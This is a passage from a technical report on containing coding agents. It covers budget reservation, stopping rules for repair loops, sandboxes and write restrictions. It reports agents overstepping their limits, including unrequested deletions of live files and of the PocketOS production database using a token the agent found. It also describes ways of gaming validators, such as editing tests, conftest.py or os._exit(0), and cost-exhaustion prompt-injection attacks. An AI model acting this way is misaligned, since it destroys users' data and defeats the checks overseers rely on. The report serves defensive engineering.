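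Two people independently labelled each report in the main catalogue as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's statement. They agreed on 101 of 113 ratings. Chance alone would produce about 35 percent agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0.837, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This high agreement does not confirm the figure of 63, which comes from a separate grouping that the labels do not reproduce. When the raters sorted the reports into eight causes, such as retry loops and uncontrolled delegation, kappa fell to 0.44, so the counts per cause, such as 27 retry loops, are rough.

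### Alerting, counting and reserving

Suppose the agent in the billing task has a cap of $5.00 and has already spent $4.60. Its next call may cost up to $0.55.

- An alert at 80 percent of the cap went out when spending passed $4.00. It blocks nothing, so the agent carries on until somebody reads the message and stops it.
- Software that counts after each call compares the total so far with the cap. Since $4.60 is below $5.00, it allows the call, and the total can end at $5.15. It refuses only the call after that.
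- Software that reserves adds the most the next call could cost before sending it. The sum of $5.15 exceeds the cap, so it refuses the call and spending stays at $4.60.

The software can work out the $0.55 in advance because it can count the input tokens before sending them and limit the number of output tokens. The same kind of limit cut off the JSON reply in the previous section. Suppose the provider charges $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A call with 100,000 input tokens and at most 30,000 output tokens costs $0.25 for the input and up to $0.30 for the output. If the model writes only 5,000 tokens, the call costs $0.30 in total, and the software releases the other $0.25 of the reservation.

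In general, let $S$ be the spending so far, $P$ the reservations for calls still running, $q$ the most that the next call can cost, and $B$ the cap. The software allows the call only if

$$S + P + q \le B.$$

If no call costs more than the amount reserved for it, spending can never exceed the budget $B$. Each permitted call keeps settled spending $S$ plus pending reservations $P$ within $B$, and settling a call never raises that sum. A system that counts costs only after each call checks only whether $S < B$ before starting the next one, so a single agent can exceed the budget by almost the full cost of one call.

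Ye and Tan count a call's tokens after it returns. They argue that software cannot know the number earlier, so a contract cannot stop a single large call from exceeding the budget. The exact number is unknown until then, but software needs only an upper bound to reserve tokens before the call. Khan reports that their system, Agent Contracts, refuses calls in advance, as his own does. In one of his comparisons, however, the Agent Contracts wrapper failed in every trial and he enforced the cap through another library, so the refusal he reports may have come from his test code.

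Khan also compared his reservation system with five alternatives on a retry loop with Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of $0.02. Three of the alternatives limited the number of steps, and two counted spending after each call. All five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, while the reservation system never did. The runs used temperature 0 and were nearly identical, so each set of 30 amounts to little more than one observation. The reservation system also never overshot in a further 160 runs at four temperatures, with two models.

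### Agents that share a budget

A shared budget is harder to enforce when agents run in parallel. Suppose two agents share a $5.00 cap and have spent $4.40 between them. Each checks the balance, finds $0.60 left, and starts a call that costs $0.55. The total reaches $5.50, although either call alone would have stayed under the cap.

Two agents can still exceed the budget together if the software checks the maximum cost in advance but records the spending only when each call returns. The software has to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step, which programmers usually ensure with a lock that admits one agent at a time. The first agent then reserves $0.55, bringing the total to $4.95, and the software refuses the second.

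Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent and needed a reservation of 31 thousandths. The table uses the same unit.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Cap | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
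| Cap split into three parts | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Cap split into three parts | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

These runs also used temperature 0, and without a lock, the agents overshoot whenever three calls together exceed the cap. The experiment shows how the race works but not how often it occurs in practice. It also shows that splitting the budget can prevent any work from being done. At a cap of 60, each sub-agent's share was 20, which was too small for any reservation.

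The split budgets in the table use Khan's own tool, written in Rust, a language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns a value. Code can spend or split one of these budgets but cannot copy or reuse it. The compiler rejected all three versions of the unlocked program that Khan translated into Rust. But for a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate did just as well, with no overshoot in 30 runs. The tool's advantage is that it protects against a developer forgetting the lock. This protection works only within a single running program, and few teams can use the tool at present because none of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue is written in Rust.

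### Delegated budgets

Ye and Tan place the budget inside a larger agreement. An agent contract has seven parts,

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi),$$

which might look like this for the billing task:

| Part | Meaning | Billing task |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | the input | the request and the current `billing/pricing.py` |
| $O$ | form and minimum quality of the output | a JSON reply with `path` and `code` |
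| $S$ | permitted tools and skills | reading files, running tests |
| $R$ | resource caps | five dollars and 20 model calls |
| $T$ | start and duration | ten minutes from activation |
| $\Phi$ | weighted success conditions | the file compiles, known prices come out right |
| $\Psi$ | conditions that end the contract | a cap or the time runs out, or the user cancels |

A contract succeeds when the total weight of its satisfied conditions reaches a chosen threshold, so it can succeed with one condition unmet unless the threshold requires all of them.

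An agent with a contract can issue smaller contracts to sub-agents. If $B$ is its own cap on some resource and $b_j$ the cap it gives to sub-agent $j$, then for every resource

$$\sum_j b_j \le B.$$

Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15 percent of a budget for coordination and surprises. An agent with $5.00 could keep $0.50 and give three sub-agents $1.50 each. If the first sub-agent finishes after spending $0.60, the remaining $0.90 returns to the reserve, bringing it to $1.40. Sub-agents can delegate again under the same rule, so the allocations stay within the original cap at any depth.

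The rule limits how much of the budget an agent allocates to its sub-agents, but not how much they spend. Each sub-agent must also stay within its share, and counting the cost after each call does not ensure this. If a call can cost up to $0.55, each of the three sub-agents could spend almost $2.05, for a total of almost $6.15.

In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, three agents researched 50 topics with a shared budget of 100,000 tokens per topic. The paper reports zero violations, but that count covers only the shared budget as a whole. Software can keep allocations within that budget with a single addition. One agent used 56,000 tokens against its own allowance of 40,000 before the software stopped it.

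In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. Contracts cut average token use by 90 percent, from 34,606 to 3,461. The contract's cap of 50,000 tokens can hardly explain this reduction, because it was more than fourteen times the average use under contracts. The agents with contracts also had at most three rounds instead of six, and their prompts included the remaining budget. These two differences probably account for most of the reduction. The number of solved problems fell from 42 to 37 (60.0 to 52.9 percent). This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

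A third experiment shows more clearly how a tight limit can lower quality. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three settings, each with its own deadline and level of reasoning effort. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, the model solved 70 percent and ran out of time on 26 percent. With 90 seconds and medium effort, it solved 86 percent and ran out of time on 10 percent. If the timed-out puzzles count as failures, the model solved about 95 percent of the puzzles it finished in each of these settings, and the deadline explains most of the gap. Ye and Tan nevertheless present reasoning effort as the control that trades accuracy against cost. They are independent researchers who tested their own software.

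### What the ceiling rests on

Reservation keeps spending below the cap only if the estimate of each call's cost is high enough. Khan's default estimator counts the bytes of the request and adds a generous margin. Across 5,190 calls, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. An estimator that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens brought the ratio close to 1, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

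The software releases the surplus after each call, so over-reservation limits a single agent mainly near the end of its budget. In a live test, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a cap of $0.05. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the software refused the other 18. The average task cost about $0.0018, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for roughly five more. But Khan measured a 5.6-fold over-reservation in this test, which means an average task needed a reservation of about $0.0103, slightly more than was left.

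Underestimating is the more serious failure, and Khan names hidden reasoning as one cause. Some models generate reasoning that users pay for but don't see, and he puts its volume at 5 to 50 times that of the visible answer. Khan says the output limit does not cover these tokens, so developers should use the provider's separate reasoning controls and add a matching amount to each reservation. This problem arises only when a provider's output limit excludes reasoning, so teams need to check the limit for each model.

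The running total also depends on what the provider reports. If a user cancels a reply midway, the final usage figure may never arrive. Khan simulated a provider that reports only half of the true cost. Spending exceeded a $0.02 cap in 666 of 1,000 sessions, and the average excess across all sessions was 13.9 percent. When the provider reported only a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by about 138 percent on average. Comparing the total with the actual bill after every third call reduced this average to 22.9 percent, though 593 sessions still went over.

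### Attackers who run up the bill

An attacker can also exhaust a budget on purpose. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, consider an attacker who controls some of what an agent reads, such as web pages, database records or error messages, but not the software that runs it. They test three attacks:

- The attacker plants text that stays in the conversation, so the user pays for it again with every later call. If 10,000 planted tokens enter after the second of 20 calls, they add 180,000 input tokens.
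- A tool returns an enormous result.
- False error messages tell the agent to try again.

The agent may still finish its task, so a higher bill can be the only sign of an attack. Chen and colleagues cite another study that found costs per query up to 658 times higher. Their own attacks raised token use at most about fivefold.

Their defence divides a task into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each one a token budget based on earlier, harmless runs. All calls pass through a gateway that reserves tokens before each call and deducts the number used afterwards. If the outcome of a call is unclear, the reservation stays in place until the gateway establishes what happened. A subtask receives its budget only once, even if the agent restarts or changes its name, so that an attacker can't obtain new budgets by repeatedly causing failures. Interrupted subtasks can draw on a separate recovery pool,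 which holds 10 percent of the total, allows at most three attempts per task and never refills.

Each budget has to cover reservations as well as spending. For example, a subtask might make three calls in turn, each of which costs $0.30 but needs a reservation of $0.55. The calls cost $0.90 in total, but the subtask needs a budget of $1.15, because $0.60 is already spent when $0.55 must be reserved for the third call.

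Chen and colleagues tested this defence on 127 customer-service and similar tasks, such as changing flights. Without attacks, it barely affected total token use or task success. When a tool returned the largest oversized result, the undefended agent used 912,800 tokens per task with Qwen3.8-Flash, one of the two models, and the defence cut this by 76.9 percent. Under the strongest planted-text attack, the defence cut token use by 22.5 percent, but the agent completed only 43 percent of tasks, compared with 57 percent without the defence. False errors hardly raised token use even without the defence, which saved 5.1 percent. The team used synthetic attacks and compared the defended agent only with their own undefended version. The guarantee also assumes that the gateway itself is secure and that the token counts are correct.

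The recovery pool affects task completion more than cost. When Chen and colleagues switched it off, Qwen completed 21 to 31 percent of tasks, depending on the type of attack. With the pool on, it completed 55 to 64 percent under attack, compared with 76 percent when there were no attacks. A strict budget alone therefore limits spending, but an attacker can still stop the work by using up the budget.

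Even a perfectly enforced budget limits only the use of the resource it counts. It does not improve the code, since generating wrong code can use as little of the budget as generating correct code. Nor does it prevent harm that takes little of the budget to cause. For example, an agent that has spent only $0.40 of a $5.00 budget can delete a customer database in a single short call.

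## Stopping conditions for generate-and-repair loops

A budget ends a loop when the money or tokens run out, which may be long after the work stopped being useful. Most loops therefore need other exits as well. In the billing task, the loop that writes and repairs `discounted_price` can end in four ways:

- The validator accepts the function, and the change moves on to the commit boundary.
- The generator declares itself finished, for example by writing a closing message or no longer requesting tools.
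- The loop reaches a limit, such as five attempts or ten minutes.
- Software detects no progress, for example because the last three versions of the file are identical or the same error keeps coming back.

According to *EET* (2026), a study of early termination, software engineering agents typically stop only when the model signals completion or they reach an iteration limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several independent stopping conditions, including a cap of typically 20 to 50 steps, and ranks no-progress detection as the most important safeguard after that cap.

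### What guarantees that a loop ends

To prove that a loop ends, programmers look for a whole number that cannot fall below zero and gets smaller on every pass. If the billing loop starts with five attempts and each pass uses up one, there can be no sixth pass. This holds whatever the generator writes, provided it cannot raise the counter. Each pass must also end, so every test and model call needs its own time limit. Otherwise, the validator could wait forever for a generated function that never returns. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, an experiment on repair loops, Arimbur (2026) stopped each test after 15 seconds.

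A loop that stops only when the validator accepts may never end. If each attempt passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that the loop is still running after $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.2$, that is 11 percent after ten attempts and about 1 percent after twenty. But $p$ can be zero. If one test requires a price of 845 cents for a discounted 995-cent item and another requires 846 for the same item, no pricing formula can satisfy both, and the loop never ends. Stopping when the generator outputs a statement that the work is finished does not guarantee an end either, because that statement is sampled text and may never appear.

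Most no-progress rules also miss some loops that make no progress. For example, a rule that stops after three identical files in a row won't stop a generator that changes one comment each time or alternates between two versions. A stricter rule continues only if fewer tests fail than on the previous attempt. If six tests fail at first, the loop can make at most six repairs, because the number of failing tests must fall each time for the loop to continue. This rule requires that the generator be unable to edit the tests. It also ends repairs that would have had to break one thing temporarily to fix two others.

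A loop can contain a perfectly good limit and still run forever:

```python
approved, feedback = False, ""
while not approved:                  # no limit
    for attempt in range(3):         # at most three attempts
        code = generate(request, feedback)
        feedback = run_tests(code)
        if feedback == "":
            break
    approved, feedback = ask_reviewer_model(code)
```

The limit of three attempts resets whenever the reviewer model sends the code back, so the total number of attempts has no bound. Capping the outer loop at four iterations would limit the total to twelve calls to `generate`.

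### Searching for loops without a limit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for this kind of mistake in real projects. They define an infinite agentic loop as a structural failure in a program, in which a feedback path can keep triggering costly actions, or actions that enlarge stored data such as the conversation, without an effective limit. "Infinite" refers to the missing limit, so the loop may well end in practice if the model happens to produce output that stops it.

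Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses source code without running it.

1. It records the loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits in a project's Python code. It also includes descriptions of eight agent frameworks, because a developer can create a loop in LangGraph, for example, by connecting steps in a diagram-like structure without ever writing `while`.
2. It builds a graph with an arrow wherever one step can lead to another.
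3. It finds the cycles in this graph and keeps those that the running program can reach and that contain costly or data-growing actions.
4. For each cycle, it determines what decides whether to continue, such as a fixed condition, the model's output or an error, and whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
5. GPT-5.5 looks at the remaining candidates and can only discard them.

Their main example comes from the open-source project bisheng. In simplified form, the code reads:

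```python
reason = None
while reason is None or reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = model(messages)
    reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(reply)
            messages.append(tool_message(call))
        else:
            break
return reply
```

As long as the model keeps requesting web searches, the software calls it again with a longer conversation. The `break` leaves only the inner `for` loop. The outer loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, so the generator controls the exit. The `else` branch is arguably worse. If the model's first request is for any other tool, the code adds nothing to the conversation and sends the same messages again, so the model is unlikely to answer differently.

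A planner in LiteRAG requests new plans from the model until one parses and passes a check, discarding the parser's errors between attempts. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and trying again, with no limit on the number of tries.

Across 6,549 repositories, the analysis found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced the candidates to 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Retries without a limit accounted for 17 of the failures, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations between agents for 14. The other six candidates were false alarms because a limit existed but was hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

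The precision of 91.9 percent (68 of 74) measures how often a report is right, so a tool could score 100 percent while missing most failures. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues also had a coding agent and a directly prompted model search the 264 projects. Hou and colleagues found seven more failures among the 239 places that only these two had flagged. That would put the tool's share of known failures at 68 out of 75, or 91 percent, but the true share could be much lower. The coding agent ran into a time or error limit in 75 projects, the directly prompted model read only 12,958 of 34,634 files, and neither searched the 6,285 projects in which the tool had found no candidates. GPT-5.5, which filtered the candidates, kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures in two repeat runs on the same candidates, so it may have discarded real failures in the first run as well. The 47 affected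 projects, 0.7 percent of the total, are therefore best read as a minimum.

### What a stopped loop leaves behind

Someone must decide in advance what happens to the unfinished work if a loop ends without acceptance. Suppose the billing function has to pass four tests: 10 percent off 1,000 cents gives 900, 15 percent off 995 cents gives 845, a discount of zero leaves the price unchanged, and a discount of 120 percent raises an error. The first attempt is the function from the start of the report, which passes the first three tests but returns minus 200 cents for a 1,000-cent item at 120 percent. The second attempt, the last before the loop reaches its limit, adds the missing error but subtracts the percentage as if it were cents, so it passes only the last two tests.

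| The software | What remains | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| returns the last attempt | a function that passes two tests and charges 990 cents instead of 900 | the last repair may have made things worse |
| returns the best checked attempt | a function that passes three tests and can produce negative prices | "best" counts tests and ignores how serious each failure is |
| rolls back | the file as it was before the task | the usable parts of the work are lost |
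| hands over to a person | the original file, both attempts and the error messages | somebody needs the time to read them |

Rolling back is the safest default for code that other software will use without further review, and it combines well with handing over. However, restoring a file does not undo a sent email or a database change. The software has to label whatever it returns as not accepted. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the loop reports an error when it reaches its limit. Without that error, the next program could treat the result of an exhausted loop as accepted.

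The choice between the last and the best attempt seems to matter in few runs. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of coding agents' runs and later tested each version with benchmark tests that the agents never saw. In 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong one. An agent with only its own tests can't recover all of these correct versions. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tried a rule for agents that changed their code after passing their own tests and never saw the tests pass again. The rule submits the last version that passed. With Qwen3.6-27B, it raised the share of solved tasks by at most 0.4 percentage points. Most of these agents finished on their own, though. If a limit stops an agent between two related edits, for example after it has renamed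 a function but before it has updated the files that call it, the last version is much more likely to be broken.

### Whether further repair rounds help

Kiecker and colleagues ran six setups for generating code, writing tests and translating between programming languages, with three inexpensive models and up to ten repair rounds. The first three or four rounds brought most of the gains, and improvements were close to zero after the fifth to seventh. How quickly the gains faded varied more between tools than between models.

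One comparison suggests that the first repair round sometimes helps more by supplying missing information than by correcting mistakes. When OpenCodeInterpreter had the tests in its initial prompt, the first round raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6 percent on average. Without the tests, the increase was 871 percent, because the error messages were the model's only source for what the tests required.

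Arimbur found a similar pattern in seven models with up to four repairs each. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate on HumanEval rose from 86.6 to 95.7 percent after one repair and to 96.3 percent after four. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.1 to 73.2 percent after one repair and to 76.8 percent after four. The first two repairs produced 76 to 95 percent of the total gain, depending on the model and benchmark. The models fixed about 77 percent of undefined-name errors but only about 45 percent of programs that ran and gave wrong answers. The pass rates can't fall as repairs are added, because a problem leaves the loop as soon as a version passes. They are also measured with the same tests that supplied the error messages.

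Starting again may be better than attempting a fifth repair. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that discarding the failed attempts at a calculated point and generating new code raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 72.6 to 82.8 percent and improved all six models tested. Restarts have to count toward the same attempt limit as repairs, because otherwise the loop could continue indefinitely.

### Security over repeated rounds

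More rounds can fix the tested behaviour while weakening something that no test covers. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, gave GPT-4o ten C and Java programs that reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities, and asked it ten times in a row to improve each one. The requests were for speed, new features, security or general improvement. Each output became the next input, with no tests and no human in between. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6 percent after five rounds, presumably compared with the first round, since the original programs had none. The average number of vulnerabilities of any severity rose from 2.1 per program in the early rounds to 6.2 in the last three.

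In one case, a request for speed led the model to remove a bounds check in the first round, and by the seventh it had written its own memory manager with several serious errors. Requests for features produced 158 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 38 for requests for security. Part of the trend probably reflects program growth, since longer programs have more room for errors. The study's loop had no reachable goal, so its results apply more to endless polishing than to repairing a failed test. Shukla and colleagues advise at most three rounds without human review.

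Adding a validator to a generate-and-repair loop does not necessarily stop the code from getting worse. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 chains of ten rounds with GPT-4o, and 43.7 percent ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. They then added a gate that rejected any change in which a static analyser, a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns, found new problems. The share of chains with hidden degradation, such as a deleted input check that matches no known pattern, rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent. The gate let these changes through because the analyser could not detect them, but that does not explain why they became more common. The model may have rewritten more code after each rejection. The measure of hidden degradation also relies on a language model as reviewer, so it is somewhat uncertain.

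The full system lowered the figure to 2.1 percent. It lists the security checks already in the code, rejects any candidate that removes one, limits the size of each change, and keeps the last accepted version when the retries run out. Rolling back to that version also protects later rounds, because each round builds on the version the previous one left.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied loops closer to ordinary repair. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote Terraform configurations for cloud servers and storage, and two validators returned errors to them for up to five rounds. In 13.8 percent of 5,968 recorded sequences, a security check that had passed later failed. On a stricter count, the share was 3.3 percent.

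The strict and inclusive counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a configuration. If two storage areas are encrypted and a repair leaves one of them unencrypted, the strict count excludes this regression because the check still passes for the other area. Agyekum and Santos call 3.3 percent the defensible figure and most of the difference a measurement artefact, but their own example is a real loss of security. The inclusive count records a regression even if one area was encrypted and the other was not, both before and after the repair. The true rate therefore lies between the two counts.

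Rounds with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds, which is a reason to keep repairs small. About 37 percent of the regressions disappeared again in a later round, usually the next one. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third round, when the average pass rate was 83.1 percent. It was 83.4 percent after the fourth round and 82.6 percent after the fifth. But configurations that passed every check had already left the loop, so the later averages cover harder cases, and the small drop in the fifth round does not show that a given configuration got worse.

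All three studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may introduce fewer vulnerabilities. But whatever the model's age, each rewrite can remove an existing protection, and a loop that responds only to failing checks will not detect the loss if no check covers that protection.

### Stopping early or late

Agents that decide for themselves when to stop tend to stop late. Cim and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both typically had a correct version after 9 steps, but Haiku then worked for another 10 steps and Luna for another 6. In the settings they analysed in detail, agents spent 48 to 63 percent of the extra steps on verification. The agents had reason to do this, since they could not see the hidden tests and needed another way to find out whether the code was right.

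Prompting the agent to stop sooner has little effect. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B after its first passing test whether to submit, it answered yes in only 6 to 7 percent of cases. When it continued, its code was usually already correct. An instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed reduced cost by 8.4 percent.

External stopping rules saved more. Yang and colleagues replayed recorded runs to calculate the submission and cost that each rule would have produced. With Qwen3.6-27B in a simple agent program, stopping at the first passing test saved 24 to 31 percent of the cost but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a repeat experiment, waiting until the tests had passed twice on unchanged code saved 22.8 percent and lowered the share solved by 1.0 point. The uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than 2 points, the margin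 they had set beforehand.

The loss from stopping early depends on what the agent would have done next:

$$\Delta Q = -\,r \cdot u \cdot \delta$$

Here $\Delta Q$ is the change in the share of solved tasks, $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, $u$ is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would later have changed its code, and $\delta$ is the average net benefit of such a change. In a second agent program, SWE-agent, the same model would have changed its code in 40 percent of stopped runs, with an average net benefit of 0.08. The rule stopped nearly nine runs in ten, which gives a loss of about 2.8 points. In the simple program, the model would have changed its code in only 10 percent of stopped runs, and the loss was 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $\delta$ was negative because late changes broke more than they repaired, so stopping early raised the share of solved tasks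 by 0.9 points.

A team can measure $r$ and $u$ from its ordinary logs, but measuring $\delta$ requires an independent judgement of which versions were correct. Until a team has that judgement, waiting for a second pass is more cautious, though even a second pass is weak evidence that security-critical code is correct. The hidden tests failed in about 30 percent of the runs in which the agent's own tests passed.

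Runs that never succeed are the other large expense. With perfect hindsight, Yang and colleagues could have saved 75 percent of the cost in the simple program, nearly half of it by abandoning hopeless runs at once. Savings without hindsight are modest. *DynSTEER* (2026), a system that monitors agents as they work, saved 8.4 percent on a set of difficult programming tasks, mostly by stopping runs that had stagnated. *AgentStop* (2026) predicts failure from how improbable the model's tokens were. On one set of web research questions, stopping at the fifth step cut wasted energy by more than 20 percent and lowered task performance by less than 5 percent. Stopping earlier sometimes saved less, probably because it is hard to predict from the first few steps how a run will end.

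## Write restrictions on files, credentials and live systems

A stopping condition limits how long an agent works, but one bad command in the first minute can still do lasting damage. In the billing task, the developer asked for one new function in `billing/pricing.py`, so every other file, the customer database and the servers that run the company's software should stay unchanged. A write restriction enforces this by blocking any change outside a permitted set.

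### What makes a restriction binding

The basic requirements are much older than language models. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses each attempt by a program to use data. It needs three properties:

- The system calls it for every access, without exception.
- The programs it controls cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

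In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended checking every access for authorization, which they called complete mediation. They also recommended denying any access that isn't expressly permitted, and giving each program only the rights its job requires, which they called least privilege.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve because an agent usually has several ways to make the same change. Suppose the agent's editing tool refuses every path except `billing/pricing.py`, but the agent can also run shell commands. It can then overwrite `billing/tax.py` with one line of shell script, and the editing tool's check never runs. If $W_i$ is the set of things the agent can change by route $i$, and $P$ is the permitted set, the restriction holds only if

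$$W_1 \cup W_2 \cup \dots \cup W_n \subseteq P.$$

Some designs send all tool calls through a single checkpoint. The Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, defines fixed points at which an agent's software consults a separate program called a Guardian. The Guardian can allow, deny, modify, defer or escalate an action (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*). However, a tool call may reveal little about what the action will do.

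### Permitted paths and the deletion of 48,000 files

A permitted-path list names the files and folders an agent may change. The software enforcing the list has to work out a path's real location before comparing it with the list, because the text of a path can be misleading. The path `billing/../payroll/salaries.csv` begins with `billing/`, but the two dots lead back out of that folder. A folder inside `billing/` can also be a link to somewhere else on the disk. The software also has to write to exactly the location it checked, because another program could replace a folder with a link between the check and the write.

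The check also has to cover every path in a command. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a case in which Claude Code had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. This command deletes the listed folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. The first three look like ordinary project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory.

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports the deletion as an allegation, so the figures below come from one person's account, as reported in the press.

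According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data, with instructions to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved replacing an old test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to other folders. These junctions pointed to the live files.

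Centrum.cz's Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači* gives the most detailed explanation of what went wrong. The agent wrote its own Python script to delete the old copy. The script was meant not to follow symbolic links, but junctions are a different kind of pointer, so it followed them and deleted the files they led to. It deleted 55,550 files in all, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. The mistake is easy to make because Python's standard test for symbolic links returns "false" for a junction, and Python had no separate test for junctions until version 3.12.

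The instruction to leave the originals alone was part of the prompt, so it could not stop the script. A check on tool calls might not have stopped it either. According to Centrum.cz, Claude Code lets users permit or forbid individual tools and control which directories the agent can access. But a check limited to a command such as `python cleanup.py` can't determine which files the script will delete. The script deleted more than 500 files per second, so a person watching the screen could have saved very little.

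The script also destroyed most of the project's local Git repository, which stored the code's version history. Git could still list 7,221 paths but could no longer restore their contents. Reddit users blamed the developer for not having a copy on a remote server. Their criticism was reasonable, but a remote copy is safe only if the agent has no credentials to delete it.

Redirected folders may also have contributed to a loss described in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, an unconfirmed post on OpenAI's user forum. The user had moved folders such as Downloads to a second drive and reports that OpenAI's coding agent erased about 240 gigabytes from that drive.

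### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox places the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out file operations for all other programs. The rules apply to the agent and every program it starts, including scripts it has just written. If the live folder in the September case had been read-only for the agent, Windows would have refused each deletion there, whether or not the script had reached the folder through a junction. The script would still have been wrong, but it would have produced error messages instead of deleting those files.

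A sandbox can be a user account with few rights, a container or a virtual machine. A container gives programs their own view of the disk but shares the kernel with the rest of the computer. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. All three fall short of Anderson's requirement that the checker be small. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, too many to analyse completely, and a single flaw or careless setting can let a program escape. In 2026, agents from more than one AI laboratory reached systems outside their test environments.

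An agent that can write to only one folder can still send a request that deletes data on a remote server, so the sandbox should also block all network connections except those on a short list. Each permitted connection counts as another route in the formula above. For example, an agent that can contact the company's Git server can change anything its account there has permission to change.

### Keeping the validator out of the agent's reach

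The sandbox also has to protect the validator from edits by the agent. In the billing task, one test requires a price of 845 cents for the 995-cent item. An agent that can edit the tests could make a wrong function pass by changing the expected price or deleting the test.

Making the test files read-only is not enough, because other files also affect the result. Pytest, a widely used Python test runner, automatically loads any `conftest.py` it finds beside the tests, and code in that file can remove tests from the run. The agent therefore must not be able to add files there. It also must not be able to change settings, installed packages or the scripts that start the validator.

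It is safer to run the decisive tests somewhere the agent has never had access to. The software copies the last accepted version of the project, inserts only the new `billing/pricing.py`, and runs the tests there. Any changes the agent made to its own copy of the tests have no effect. The agent can still write new tests, but they do not count towards the verdict until a person accepts them.

Tests usually run in the same process as the code they test, so that code can still stop them from running. Python's `os._exit(0)` ends a process immediately and reports success to the operating system. If `pricing.py` contains this line at the top, the process can end before any test runs, and software that checks only the reported status will accept the file. To prevent this, the validator can run the function in a separate process with few rights, collect the prices it returns and compare them with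 the expected prices outside that process. This precaution is worth the effort because generators sometimes exploit weak tests.

### Credentials and the PocketOS deletion

If a file contains a credential, such as a password or an access token, permission to read that file can also let an agent change a remote system. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a production database this way. The database belonged to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

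1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the cloud provider Railway.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
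4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway's programming interface asked for no confirmation and deleted the production volume at once.

The deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog. The two accounts describe the request the same way but differ on other points.

| Question | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
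|---|---|---|
| Could a token have narrower rights? | No, every token could do everything | Yes, down to one environment in one project, but this token covered the whole account |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the deleted volume, and the newest usable copy was three months old | Railway keeps further copies off site, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
| Was the data lost? | Three months of bookings were missing | Railway recovered the database |

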